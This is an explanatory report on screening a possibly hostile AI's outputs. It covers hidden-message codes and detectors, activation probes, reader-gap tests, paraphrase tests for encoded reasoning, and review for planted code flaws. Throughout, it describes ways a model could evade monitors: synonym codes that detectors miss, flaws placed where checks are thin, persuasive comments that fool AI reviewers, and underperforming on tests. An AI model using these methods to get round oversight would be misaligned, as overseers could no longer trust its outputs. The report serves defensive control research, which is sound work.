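
The rewriter broke almost every synonym message it received, but at the strict threshold the detector sent it only one, so a better rewriter would not have helped. The sensitive threshold worked much better, but it also led the rewriter to alter a third of the clean texts. The researchers had chosen that threshold because it best balanced misses and false alarms on a collection in which three quarters of the texts carried messages. False alarms matter little in such a collection because few of its texts are clean.

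The token-rank code was easy to catch because it uses the model's second-ranked token about half the time, even where only the top-ranked one makes sense. One coded answer about time management contained "pro Crastination", "calenders" and "schedulING", which any proofreader would have noticed.

The synonym version of the same answer changed one word in 66 tokens, from "crucial" to "important". If that swap changed the word's log probability by 1, the average over the text would change by only 0.015. In a later test, a panel of ten versions of the detector all flagged this coded answer, but nine also flagged the clean original. A detector trained only on synonym messages had an AUROC of 0.738, hardly better than the one shared across all three carriers, so training on the other two carriers does not explain the shared detector's weak performance on synonyms.

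Of the 17 features, the ten that described token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.891 by themselves. Adding the other seven raised it only to 0.897.

### A sender who changes carrier

Dimgba and Williams also ran a small test in which the sender could respond to failure. They took 48 of the answers and gave the sender four attempts at each, with the detector at a sensitive setting. Half the attempts started with token rank and half with synonyms. After each attempt the sender learned whether the receiver had recovered the whole message.

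A sender that always repeated its first attempt delivered 10 bits per round across the 48 answers. One that could vary its code but not its carrier reached 12 bits by the last round. A sender that could change carrier delivered 19 bits in every round from the second on. Every token-rank message failed, so the sender switched to synonyms, which carried all the successful messages. Making the rewriter choose its words at random didn't help, as the sender then delivered 20 bits instead of 19.

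This is weak evidence about how much switching helps. The gain came from six of the 48 answers and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Most versions of the detector had also been trained on the same answers. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, though, and a producer that already knew about such detectors could use synonyms from the start, without any feedback.

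The main experiment also has limits. It used small models and three fixed codes, and it included only the 104 answers on which all three codes worked. The rewritten clean answers scored as close in meaning to the originals on automated measures, but nobody checked whether rewriting had changed the facts. The results are better evidence of how the policies compare than of any particular catch rate.

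### When messages are rare

Three quarters of the texts in that experiment carried messages. A company would expect a far smaller share, so a text flagged there would be less likely to carry a message than one flagged in the experiment.

Suppose one output in 1,000 carries a token-rank message, and the company uses the strict threshold, which catches 49% of these messages and flags 0.96% of clean texts. Out of a million outputs:

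- 1,000 carry messages, and the detector flags 490 of them.
- 999,000 are clean, and the detector flags about 9,590 of them.

Of the 10,080 flags, 490 are correct, or about one in 20. At the sensitive threshold, the detector would catch all 1,000 messages but also flag about 336,000 clean texts, so about one flag in 340 would be correct. For synonym messages, the strict threshold is no better than chance, since the detector flagged coded and clean texts at the same rate, one in 104.

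The share of correct flags may be even lower than one in 20. The false-positive rate of 0.96% comes from a single false alarm among 104 clean texts, which is also compatible with a true rate of 5%. At that rate, about one flag in 100 would be correct.

The low share of flagged texts that actually contain a coded message matters less if a flag only triggers an automatic rewrite, but a company that shut down the untrusted AI at the first flag would almost certainly be acting on a clean text.

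Flags are more informative when counted over many outputs. If the producer hid token-rank messages in 100 of 1,000 outputs, the company could expect about 58 flags instead of the usual ten, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. To know that ten is usual for this producer, though, the company needs texts it knows to be clean. Synonym messages would not increase the number of flags.

### Unfamiliar codes and unfamiliar writers

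A classifier learns whatever separates the clean texts from the coded ones in its training data, and the hidden message may not be the main difference. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 detectors in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* and found that most research relies on the same collections: 46 detectors used tweets, 43 used film reviews and 31 used news articles. Researchers usually take sentences from a collection as the clean texts, then make the coded ones by having a language model continue the openings of those sentences. A detector can do well on this test just by recognising machine writing, which doesn't help with screening an AI. Dimgba and Williams avoided the problem by making the clean and coded texts with the same models.

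A new code can also leave a smaller trace than the codes in the training data, or a different one. For example, a detector trained to flag improbable tokens will miss a code that uses only common words. If the company updates its producer and the new version uses rarer words, clean texts may start to cross the old threshold and cause false alarms.

One remedy is to train detectors on more varied examples. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) further trained a language model on a mixture of codes and text collections, and reports better accuracy than earlier detectors on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. Detectors of this type are still uncommon, and varied training doesn't help if the code leaves too little to find. *HiTMS* (2026), which presents a method for spreading a message over several texts, trained one detector on a mixture of all the method's settings. On text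 from Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, the detector's AUROC was generally around 0.5, and larger detectors did no better. Yan and Murawaki had similar results with their range-coding method, which also fooled three human judges.

A detector's AUROC near 0.5 can mean that the code is good or that the detector is poor. To distinguish the two, Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, included a deliberately flawed code as a control. Four trained detectors scored close to 0.5 on a code designed to preserve the writer's token probabilities, and the strongest of them reached only 0.585 on the flawed code. A detector that could calculate the writing model's probabilities did better, scoring up to 0.67. The company can build that kind of detector because it runs the producer and can read its probabilities. But the detector would compare the producer's text with those same probabilities, so it would miss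 a message that the producer had encoded in the probabilities themselves.

Fleshman also ran a test that counts extremely improbable tokens over hundreds of thousands of words. It easily caught the flawed code, but it also flagged honest text from a standard sampling program, whose rounding errors make the rarest tokens slightly too rare. So even a large, real anomaly may be caused by a software bug.

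### Looking inside the model

The company can also examine the producer's activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it turns a prompt into text. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained Llama and Ministral models to leak a four-letter secret from their prompts by hiding one bit in each of the next 32 tokens. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict the hidden bits.

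Probes on the final layer of the altered models predicted 95–100% of the bits correctly under most of the coding schemes, while those on the original models levelled off at around 60%. Using these probes requires knowing the code. A second type of probe requires only the secrets, and it also separated altered models from originals, though less sharply.

The researchers turned to activations because they doubt that output statistics can expose this kind of tampering. They point out that any further training shifts a model's word frequencies, so a shift is not evidence of a message. However, their calculation that a model could hide 10 bits per token with almost no shift is unconvincing. It divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, one for each 10-bit string, and assumes that the most likely token in the group the message requires has a probability of 30%. Since all the probabilities add up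 to 1, the most likely tokens in the 1,024 groups can't average more than about 0.1%.

A follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), tested two types of probe on five altered models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each type missed one model, but together they flagged all five, at a threshold set on the original models to give 5% false positives. A model with innocent further training might therefore trigger more false alarms. The researchers also showed that a model can be trained to evade both probes. Detection returned for all five models when the test prompts followed one template, such as a request for help in which only the task changed.

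These methods ask a lot of the screener:

- It needs the model's activations. The company has them, but a customer who receives only the text does not.
- It needs an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. If an attacker tampered with the producer, an earlier copy may exist. If the producer acquired its own aims in ordinary training, there may never have been a clean version.
- It needs to know what the message might be about. The researchers planted the secrets themselves and trained the probes to find them, whereas the company could only guess at the contents of a note to a later copy of the producer.

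The probes also assess the model rather than a particular manual. The company could run them before it starts using a producer, by planting dummy secrets in test prompts. A positive result would be a reason to stop using that producer, since rewriting its manuals would not remove the cause.

### Treating everything or only what is flagged

Treating every output has a cost for each clean text, in work and in damage. Treating only flagged outputs saves most of that cost but lets the detector's misses through. Let *p* be the share of outputs that carry a message, *t* the detector's catch rate and *f* its false-positive rate. Let *c* be the cost of treating a clean text and *L* the loss from a message that gets out. If the treatment always works and the detector itself is free, treating everything is cheaper when

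p(1 − t)L > (1 − p)(1 − f)c

Suppose again that one output in 1,000 carries a message, and that the detector uses the strict threshold. If messages are hidden in token ranks, treating every output is cheaper than relying on the detector when a leak costs more than about 1,900 times as much as treating a clean text. If they are hidden in the choice of synonyms, the ratio falls to about 1,000. The company should use the lower ratio, because a hostile producer would choose the carrier that the detector misses.

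Some treatments take so little work that the company should apply them to everything, such as reformatting code and deleting invisible characters that the text doesn't need. Paraphrasing the parser's manual takes more work, since somebody has to check the result. But the company publishes few manuals, and if the producer has seen confidential documents, a leak could easily cost a thousand times as much as an afternoon of checking.

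Treating only flagged outputs makes more sense when the company releases thousands of texts a day and the producer has seen nothing secret, or when treatment means an expert reading every line. It can also suit contracts and other texts that rewriting could spoil. In these cases the company needs a catch rate measured on its own producer's writing and on the carriers the producer could use. Without one, the cautious assumption is that the detector catches coded texts no more often than it flags clean ones. Then *t* equals *f*, the formula no longer depends on the detector, and the company should treat everything whenever pL is greater than (1 − p)c.

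## Detecting coded messages from what a reader gains

A coded message may leave no trace in a text's statistics, but it is only useful if it helps its receiver do something. Anwar and colleagues test for this by showing the same text to two equally able readers, one of whom may know the code, and comparing how much it improves their scores on a task. Unlike a detector based on Cachin's definition, the test needs no clean texts. In principle, it can catch a message that no statistical detector could.

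### Measuring the gain

Usable information is the gain in a reader's score on a task from seeing the text:

I = score with the text − score without it

Both scores are the best the reader could achieve. The measure depends on the reader, so a manual in French holds no usable information for someone who reads only English.

The steganographic gap is the informed reader's gain minus the other reader's gain, or I_rec − I_sen. The subscripts stand for "receiver" and "sentinel", the paper's names for the two readers. The normalised gap is the share of the informed reader's gain that the other reader misses:

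1 − I_sen / I_rec

The normalised gap is 0 if both readers gain equally and 1 if only the informed reader gains. It is undefined if the informed reader gains nothing, because the formula then divides by zero.

Suppose the producer read confidential documents before it wrote the parser's manual. The company starts a fresh copy of the producer, which hasn't seen the documents, and asks it 1,000 yes-or-no questions about them. In this invented example, the copy gets 500 right without the manual and 700 with it. A trusted model gets 500 right without the manual and 520 with it. The gains in accuracy are 0.20 and 0.02, so the gap is 0.18 and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.9. Chance would typically shift the gap by about 0.03. With only 100 questions, it would shift the gap by about 0.10, and a gap of 0.18 would be weak evidence of a coded message.

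### Coin flips and loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the notes that a model writes while working out an answer, so the writer was also the informed reader. For the coin-flip task, they trained three versions of a model: one used no code words, one used only "Sun" and "Moon", and one could also use "East" and "West". They then compared how much each version's notes helped that version with how much they helped the others.

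| Code words the writer used | Code words the other reader knew | I_rec | I_sen | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four | None | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Four | Two | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |

In the "four and two" case, the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29. A reader who guesses a coin flip is right about half the time, so a gain of 0.52 is about the most any notes could give. The reader who knew only "Sun" and "Moon" still got 71% of that gain. When the same version played both readers, the gap was close to zero.

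The number of code words a reader doesn't know would not have predicted these results. The other reader lacked two code words in both the second and third rows, but the gap was 0.29 in one row and 0.70 in the other. A reader who knows half of a code can presumably work out much of the rest from context.

Readers can also work out a simple code without being told it if they have enough time to think. When the researchers made two ordinary models think for longer about notes that used "Sun" and "Moon", the gap shrank, and the models more often stated what the two words meant. A company that gives its trusted reader too little time to think would therefore overestimate the gap.

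The test also caught all six codes that the researchers hid in loan summaries, including the two that survived both paraphrasers. The informed model was right every time, while a model trained on ordinary summaries was right between 48% and 74% of the time, depending on the code.

Part of the largest difference was spurious. The summaries with coded headings were longer and more hedged than those the second model had trained on, so it accepted applications regardless of the finances. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised its accuracy from 48% to 65%.

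### Signals that anyone can read

A gap between two readers can reveal only information that one gets and the other doesn't. In another loan experiment, the correct decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. The researchers trained a model to write negative summaries for the English applicants and positive summaries for the Welsh. An untrained copy of the model could also read the tone, and it and the trained model both made the right decision 88% of the time, so there was no gap.

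The normalised gap was −1 here rather than 0 because the untrained copy did worse without the summaries and so gained twice as much from them (0.22 against 0.11). A manual whose open arguments led engineers to choose a risky setting would also pass the test, because those arguments would sway both readers.

The researchers also asked both models to name the applicant's nationality from the summary. Neither gained anything from reading it, so the reported gap was 0. But the trained model had taken nationality into account when writing those summaries, so a gap of 0 is poor evidence that a text is clean when neither reader gains from it.

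### Choosing the reader and the task

The second reader has to be about as able as the first. One experiment put some of the words in a model's notes into a simple cipher. A smaller model, as the second reader, gained more from lightly enciphered notes than the informed reader gained from plain ones, because it started from a lower score. The gap was therefore negative even though part of the text was in code. A weak reader can also cause a false alarm by missing something that nobody hid. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several readers, since a gap that persists with very able ones is better evidence of a code.

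A model closely related to the producer may also be a poor choice. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, then asked other models to find a secret word in it. The gap was smaller for readers based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. This may be because models from the same family share habits that help them read each other's codes, although GPT-5's stricter safeguards may also have held it back.

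The choice of task matters just as much. The simple cipher changed letters but left digits alone, so readers could still use enciphered notes to answer maths questions, and the gap stayed near zero. On the same notes, the gap rose sharply when readers had to tell whether the writer had said it was being tested.

The size of the gap depends on how useful the message is for the task, not on its length. One hidden bit that decides a loan produces a large gap, while a long message about something else produces none. In the manual example, suppose the message gave the answers to ten of the company's 1,000 questions. The copy would have guessed about five of those correctly anyway, so its score would rise by only 0.005, which is far too small to notice.

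### Three conditions, and a reader who may not try

According to Anwar and colleagues, the test needs three things:

- **A text that the auditor can replay.** Both readers have to see the same text separately.
- **Responses that are safe to try.** If a reader answers the text with a command, the auditor has to be able to score the command without running it on real systems.
- **Effects that show soon.** The test misses a message that its receiver will use only months later.

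A model's reasoning generally meets all three. But the informed reader also has to try its best, and one that knows about the test may not. Anwar and colleagues argue that underperforming on purpose is harder here than in an ordinary test. A reader that ignored the text would look suspicious, so it would have to match the second reader's ability without knowing what that was.

This is less reassuring for the manual, because a copy of the producer that received a message about the confidential documents can still guess on the yes-or-no questions. It would then get about half of them right, the same score expected from a copy that had neither seen the documents nor received a message about them.

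### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a different test for codes in a model's reasoning. Modern models learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching right answers. A model might learn to store extra working in its formatting, such as the choice between a numbered and a bulleted list, and use it a few lines later. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) looked for such codes in four steps:

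1. Collect 10,000 pieces of reasoning that led to correct answers on maths problems, all written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which has not yet had this reinforcement learning, and train one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on maths problems.

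If the original reasoning had held a useful code that the paraphrases lacked, the second copy should have done worse, but the two copies scored almost the same. The reasoning itself clearly mattered, because copies trained to skip it or to count to 3,000 instead did poorly.

Paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is still working would be more direct, but interrupting the model can make it less accurate. In an exploratory trial, just asking the model to split its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%.

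Anthropic has since repeated the test on newer models. In the system card it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic describes the "likely absence" of encoded reasoning. Because the test took so much work, Anthropic ran it on an earlier version of the model, though that version had already completed most of its reinforcement learning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error had exposed about 8% of this model's reasoning to the system that assigns rewards. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to disguise it, so there was a particular reason to check this one.

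### Objections to the retraining test

Two copies may score alike because there was no code, or because the code survived the paraphrasing and both copies learned it. For instance, the light paraphraser, which used instructions that Anwar and colleagues had adapted from Anthropic's, removed only one of the six loan codes. The copies may also score alike because neither learned the code from the examples, even if the original model relied on it.

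A difference between the copies would also be hard to interpret, because the paraphraser might have dropped a necessary step or written in a style that was harder for the base model to learn.

In the discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, one reader worries that a paraphrase could preserve a code in a new form. For example, if the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, the second copy could learn to use bullets for the same purpose. Roger, who wrote the post and was an author of the 2023 paraphrasing experiments, replies that the paraphraser varied its wording at random and must have broken at least a fifth of any links between the original signals and their paraphrased forms. The true effect of a code would then be at most about five times the measured difference, or roughly 7 percentage points, whereas reasoning as a whole added more than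 50. Roger bases the "fifth" on his impression from reading the paraphrases, and he presents the argument only as a rough sketch.

Another reader doubts that maths problems give a model any incentive to hide its working, especially if nothing penalises long reasoning. Roger agrees that shorter reasoning would be worth testing, but he thinks the result still counts against the idea that models will drift into codes simply because English is inefficient.

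### From a model's reasoning to a manual

When a model uses a code in its own reasoning, it is both the writer and the reader, and the code's purpose is usually to help it get the answer right. The company doesn't know who might read a coded message in the parser's manual or what the message would be for.

The retraining test is of little use for checking the manual. A hidden note to an accomplice doesn't help anyone write a better manual, so a model trained on paraphrased manuals should write them just as well as one trained on the originals. The test also needs thousands of texts, and the company has one manual. The company could still use the test on the producer's reasoning, if it plans to rely on that reasoning to understand what the producer is doing.

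The gap is more useful if the likely receiver is a later copy of the producer, because the company can make such a copy itself. The company can also plant a subject for the message instead of guessing one. For example, it could add an invented customer to the confidential documents, choosing one of two names at random, and have the producer write a manual. It would then give the manual to a fresh copy and ask which name was in the documents. The company knows the right answer and can repeat the trial hundreds of times. But the producer may detect the test and send no message, or the copy may conceal that it knows the answer.

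If the receiver is outside, a copy of the producer may be unable to read the message even if it tries. If the producer used a public-key scheme, the copy would lack the private key and gain nothing, so the gap would be zero. An attacker who poisoned the producer's training might also have taught it to write a code but not to read it. The loan model that couldn't name the nationality behind its own summaries suggests that a model can write a code it can't read.

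If a large gap persists with several able readers, the company therefore has good reason to withhold the manual and investigate the producer. It still has reason to do the rewriting when the gap is small, because it may have tested the wrong reader or asked the wrong question.

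## Reviewing code for planted flaws

A planted flaw survives paraphrasing and canonical form, so a person or a program has to find it by examining the code. Engineers are used to looking for honest mistakes, which tend to occur where the work is confusing. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware EviLLM* that deliberately injected flaws don't follow this pattern, so they can be hard to spot even for people who are good at finding human errors. A hostile author can put a flaw where checks are thin, such as in untested code that handles a rare error. If it has the usual analysis tools, it can also try several flaws and keep one that the tools miss. A reviewer would therefore probably catch a smaller share of planted flaws than of ordinary bugs.

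The flaw itself can look exactly like a mistake. Suppose the parser stores a name in a space of 64 bytes:

```c
char name[64];
if (n <= 64) {
    memcpy(name, input, n);
    name[n] = 0;
}
```

C numbers these bytes from 0 to 63. If n is 64, the last line writes a zero just past the end of the space, so the check should have been `n < 64`. Many honest programmers have made this error, and nothing in the code shows whether the producer made it on purpose. The reviewer can reject the code without knowing, but the answer affects what the company does next, because one planted flaw is a reason to distrust everything else the producer has made.

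### Two human cases

The computer scientist Scott Craver started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005. Entrants in 2008 had to write a program that blacks out part of a picture. The picture format stored each colour as a number written in digits, from 0 for dark to 255 for bright. John Meacham's winning program replaced every digit in the chosen area with a zero. The area looked black, but a bright dot had become "000" and a dark one "0", so anyone who opened the file as text could use the number of digits to recover what had been blacked out.

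Looking at the finished picture would not reveal this flaw. A better test would be to run the program on two pictures that differ only in the area to be blacked out and check that the resulting files are identical. A reviewer could also have caught the flaw by asking why the program replaced digits one at a time instead of writing a single 0 for each number.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on most Linux systems, was a real attack. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for about two years and became a maintainer. In February 2024 the project published a release containing the backdoor, which let the holder of a secret key run commands on some systems through the program that handles remote logins.

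Jia Tan had put the parts of the backdoor where reviewers rarely look. The harmful code was in compressed files that supposedly held test data, and the script that started its extraction was in the release archive but not in the public source code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer. Comparing the archive with the public source would have exposed the extra script, and requiring a documented origin for every test file would have led reviewers to question the compressed files.

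Investigators later found a smaller change by Jia Tan that could easily pass for a typo. Before building the program, one of the project's build systems compiled a few lines of code to test whether the computer supported Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. A stray full stop in those lines made the test fail every time, so the program was built without that protection.

Jia Tan's good record probably helped get these changes accepted. A hostile AI could build a similar record by writing fifty good libraries before a flawed one. But an unknown author can get flawed code accepted too. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel as ordinary contributions and got some of them past its reviewers.

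### What static analysers can check

A static analyser examines code without running it. Its simplest rules look for patterns, such as a call to a function that programmers often misuse. Data-flow rules follow a value through the program. Whoever writes such a rule lists where untrusted data enters, where it could do damage, and which checks make it safe. In the parser, untrusted data enters when the program reads a length from a document, and it could do damage when `memcpy` copies that many bytes. The analyser reports any path from the read to the copy that has none of the listed checks.

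The code above has a check, so a simple data-flow rule would accept it. A more thorough analyser, which works out the range of values n can take, could find that n may be 64 and report the error. Neither would report a backdoor that accepts one particular malformed date, because that code breaks no general rule of programming. Somebody would have to specify which dates are valid for the analyser to catch it. The analyser can't infer the company's requirements or the producer's motives from the code.

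Adding rules helps only up to a point. Ryu and colleagues say that a bug-finding tool either has gaps an attacker can exploit or produces many false alarms, and that people still need to know the code well to deal with the alarms.

An analyser can also miss a flaw because it never examined the code. Some can't analyse macros, which are shorthand that the compiler expands, or parts that the build doesn't compile. Evron (2026) adds in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* that many analysers let programmers silence a warning with a special comment in the code. This is convenient for known false alarms, but an untrusted author shouldn't be able to do it, so the company should switch the feature off.

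### What people notice

Two recent studies suggest that people reviewing code often don't notice a planted flaw. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them PhD students. Each received a clean and a backdoored version of the code defining two AI models, four files in all. The backdoors changed only 1–1.5% of a file and matched the style of the surrounding code.

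The participants first had 15 minutes to choose their preferred version of each model, with no hint that anything was wrong. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored version of one model, and ten chose the backdoored version of the other. They gave reasons such as coding style and how well the code was organised, and none raised a security concern.

The researchers then warned the participants that the files might contain a backdoor, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found one of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other. Several marked harmless code as suspicious instead.

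That is one success in 28 chances, but five minutes is very little time to review an unfamiliar file, and Briglia and colleagues treat the results only as qualitative evidence. In other ways the task was easier than a real review. The participants didn't have to find the right file among hundreds, and they could compare the altered file with a clean version, which the company doesn't have for a new parser.

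Ryu and colleagues studied 21 programmers, mostly graduate students with security training, who solved two coding problems with ChatGPT's help. The researchers tampered with that help, using a different method for each of two groups, so that the code for each problem contained a flaw. In one group, 7 of 8 participants submitted both flaws, and in the other, 10 of 13 did. Only two participants reported anything odd. One of them still submitted flawed code, and the other submitted clean code but thought the odd text was left over from a previous participant.

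The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, and nobody had asked them to look for an attack. The study therefore shows that engineers who use an AI's code in their ordinary work provide little protection. It does not measure how well a dedicated reviewer would do.

Participants who said in a survey afterwards that they had considered that the code might be malicious tended to have missed fewer flaws (a correlation of −0.44). This is weak evidence that awareness helps, because the researchers tested several correlations in a small group, and noticing something odd may have led people to say they had considered an attack.

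### How AI reviewers compare

AI models can read a whole code library without getting tired, but they raise many alarms. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested six models on 247 files with known security flaws, taken from real projects, and on 250 files in which developers had fixed such a flaw. The median file had 707 lines, and the median fix changed five lines. The researchers also checked whether the models had identified the known flaw or flagged the file for some other reason.

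The table shows results for the two newest models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, with a neutral prompt and with one asserting that the code was free of a particular type of flaw. The last column is the product of the first and third.

| Model and prompt | Flawed files flagged | Fixed files flagged | Flags on flawed files that named the known flaw | Known flaws found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
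| Opus 4.5, neutral | 95.7% | 88.0% | 54.0% | 52% |
| Opus 4.5, told the code was safe | 88.8% | 71.2% | 61.5% | 55% |
| Sonnet 4.5, neutral | 97.4% | 95.7% | 42.4% | 41% |
| Sonnet 4.5, told the code was safe | 75.5% | 54.9% | 58.5% | 44% |

A flag by itself is almost no evidence of a flaw here. If half of all files had a known flaw, a flag from Opus 4.5 with the neutral prompt would raise the chance that a file had one from 50% to only 52%. A screener has to read the model's reason for the flag, and Opus gave a wrong reason for 46% of the flawed files it flagged.

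The researchers checked 240 of the alarms that the six models raised on fixed files and found that a quarter pointed to other real bugs. For Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. If its sample was typical, Opus raised a false alarm on about 37% of the fixed files. The two most common causes of false alarms were overlooking a check already in the code and making a false claim about what the code does. In one case, Opus misread the order of operations in C and reported an overflow that couldn't happen.

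All six models flagged fewer flawed files when told that the code was safe. For the two in the table, the flags that disappeared were ones that had given the wrong reason, and both models still found about as many known flaws as before. Older models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging 97.2% of the flawed files to 3.6%, and it correctly identified only eight flaws.

Models released since then may do better, but these bugs were accidental, and planted ones may be harder to find. Alexopoulos and colleagues also could not rule out that the models they tested had seen some of the fixes in their training data.

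### Text that sways the reviewer

The producer can write comments that make its code look safe, and studies disagree about how much this helps. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested eight models on 100 code samples, each with eight variants of the comments. Some variants included a false claim that a security team had approved the code. Misleading comments didn't significantly lower detection overall, and elaborate ones worked no better than simple ones. The models mostly missed flaws that are hard to find anyway, such as errors that depend on the timing of two operations. However, Evron notes that the study recorded 28 cases in which a comment caused a miss.

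Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* found that the effect of misleading comments depends on the model. Small numbers of them left one leading model largely unaffected, while a weaker model detected less with every variant.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested the text around the code, including the description of a proposed change. They asked two popular AI review tools to judge changes that reintroduced 33 known flaws. The tools rejected 29 of the changes when the descriptions were bland, but approved 32 when the text was tailored to persuade them. Simple claims of authority had not helped get the changes approved, which agrees with Thornton. The danger therefore seems to come from arguments fitted to the particular code and reviewer, which a capable producer could write.

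### Whether AI can replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents have made human review unnecessary for most code. He says they can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team more cheaply than people can. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on reviews, yet in a Microsoft study he cites, researchers concluded that reviews don't catch deep logic errors. He expects that a person who has to approve AI-written code will fall behind and start approving whatever looks right and passes the tests.

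The studies of human reviewers support the second half of Monperrus's argument, but he presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence concerns how well agents repair ordinary bugs. The human and AI studies used different code, so their figures can't show whether human or AI reviewers are better at finding planted flaws.

Monperrus answers several objections. One is that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, while a model may approve it without flagging its uncertainty. He suggests training reviewing models to flag when they are uncertain, and accepting code only if several models all approve it.

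Evron found that the software around the model can also cause silent approval, a problem that a better model would not fix. He examined 12 open-source AI scanners, including two that he helps maintain. A report with no findings may mean that the code is clean, that the model missed a flaw, or that the model never saw the code. In one of his own scanners, fixed rules remove 96.4% of functions before any model reads them. In one test, six scanners left out the same flawed code before their model could read it, and five of them didn't mention the omission in their reports. Three scanners treated a reply they couldn't interpret as if the model had found nothing wrong.

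Another objection is that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write. Suppose two AI reviewers each find 52% of flaws. If their misses are independent, together they find about 77%. If they miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing. Monperrus recommends models that specialise in security, but a specialised version of the producer's own model might still miss the same flaws. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently raises one on 37% of sound files, 60% of sound files get at least one.

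Monperrus accepts that instructions hidden in code to sway the reviewer are a new danger that nobody has fully solved. He would also keep human approval for high-risk changes. A parser that comes from a possibly hostile AI and will read strangers' documents in a dozen products is surely a high-risk change.

### Setting up the review

The company should tell its reviewers that the producer may have planted a flaw. A general warning and five minutes did little to help Briglia's participants, so reviewers also need enough time and a specific task, such as tracing every length that the parser reads from a document.

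Reviewers should first read the code without the producer's comments, descriptions or claims about its work. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions, commit messages (the notes programmers attach to changes) and comments, the AI tools again detected the flaws that this text had caused them to miss. Removing only the descriptions was not always enough. But Thornton found that weaker models missed more flaws without comments because they lost helpful context. Reviewers can recover that context by reading the code again with the comments restored, as long as they don't drop a concern from the first reading just because a comment explains it away.

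It also makes sense to hide who wrote the code, so that reviewers don't approve it quickly because its author has a good record. Reviewers will usually know that the parser came from the producer, but the company could mix in code from other authors. It should keep the reviewers' comments from the producer, because the producer could use them to learn what the reviewers look for.

At least one AI reviewer should come from a different model family than the producer. A copy of the producer would share its blind spots and, if the producer is hostile, might deliberately approve a flaw. A static analyser is a useful addition because it works differently. Of the four defences that Thornton tested, checking the models' answers against a static analyser did best, detecting 96.9% of the flaws and recovering 47% of those the models had missed. Evron advises letting any one check raise a concern without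 confirmation from another. He also wants reports to list every file or function that a scanner skipped and to record errors as "not analysed". The company can test its scanners by renaming or moving a file with a known flaw, without changing what the program does, and checking whether they still report the flaw.

Code is easier to read carefully when the producer is asked to submit it in small changes. The AI tools rejected 29 of 33 flawed changes, while Opus 4.5 found about half of the known flaws in whole files. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tools could look up each project's history, which contained the original fix. But a producer can spread a flaw over several small changes that each look harmless. Evron found that scanners that read only changed files can miss a deleted safety check, or an unchanged file that a change elsewhere has made unsafe. The company therefore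 still needs to review the whole library before release.

The most demanding practice is to require a reason for every line that affects security, such as a length check, a write to memory or a fixed value. The reviewer should write the reason, because one from the producer could be persuasive but false. For the name field, the reviewer might write that n can be at most 63, since the last byte has to hold the final zero, and then see that the code allows 64. Asking for a reason would also have exposed the digit-by-digit zeros in Meacham's program. If the parser had 150 such lines and each took ten minutes, the review would take 25 hours, which is reasonable for a library that a dozen products will use.

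A reviewer can still accept a plausible reason for a flawed line, so the company should also run the code. In *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a tool that feeds programs many generated inputs detected backdoors in 90% of runs on individual changes and 83% of runs on whole releases.

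## Tests in which AI models planted flaws in code

Most of the bugs used to test AI reviewers were accidental. To learn how well a review catches deliberately planted flaws, researchers usually have an AI model write them. These experiments can also measure the model's ability to plant flaws when told to and its inclination to plant them without instruction. A company deciding how far to trust the model that writes its code needs evidence of both, because a model can be good at planting flaws but rarely inclined to do it, or the reverse.

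### How such a test works

A test of ability has five parts. For the parser, they might look like this:

1. Researchers ask the model for a function that reads dates from a document.
2. They give the model a hidden aim, by telling it to make the function accept one particular malformed date and to keep this from the reviewer. They could also train the model to do this, so that the prompt looks innocent.
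3. They run the function on ordinary dates and discard it if it fails, because the company would never install it.
4. They run it on the malformed date and confirm that it really does accept it.
5. They mix the flawed functions with honest ones and give them all to a reviewer, who doesn't know which are which. They count how many flaws the reviewer catches and how many honest functions it flags.

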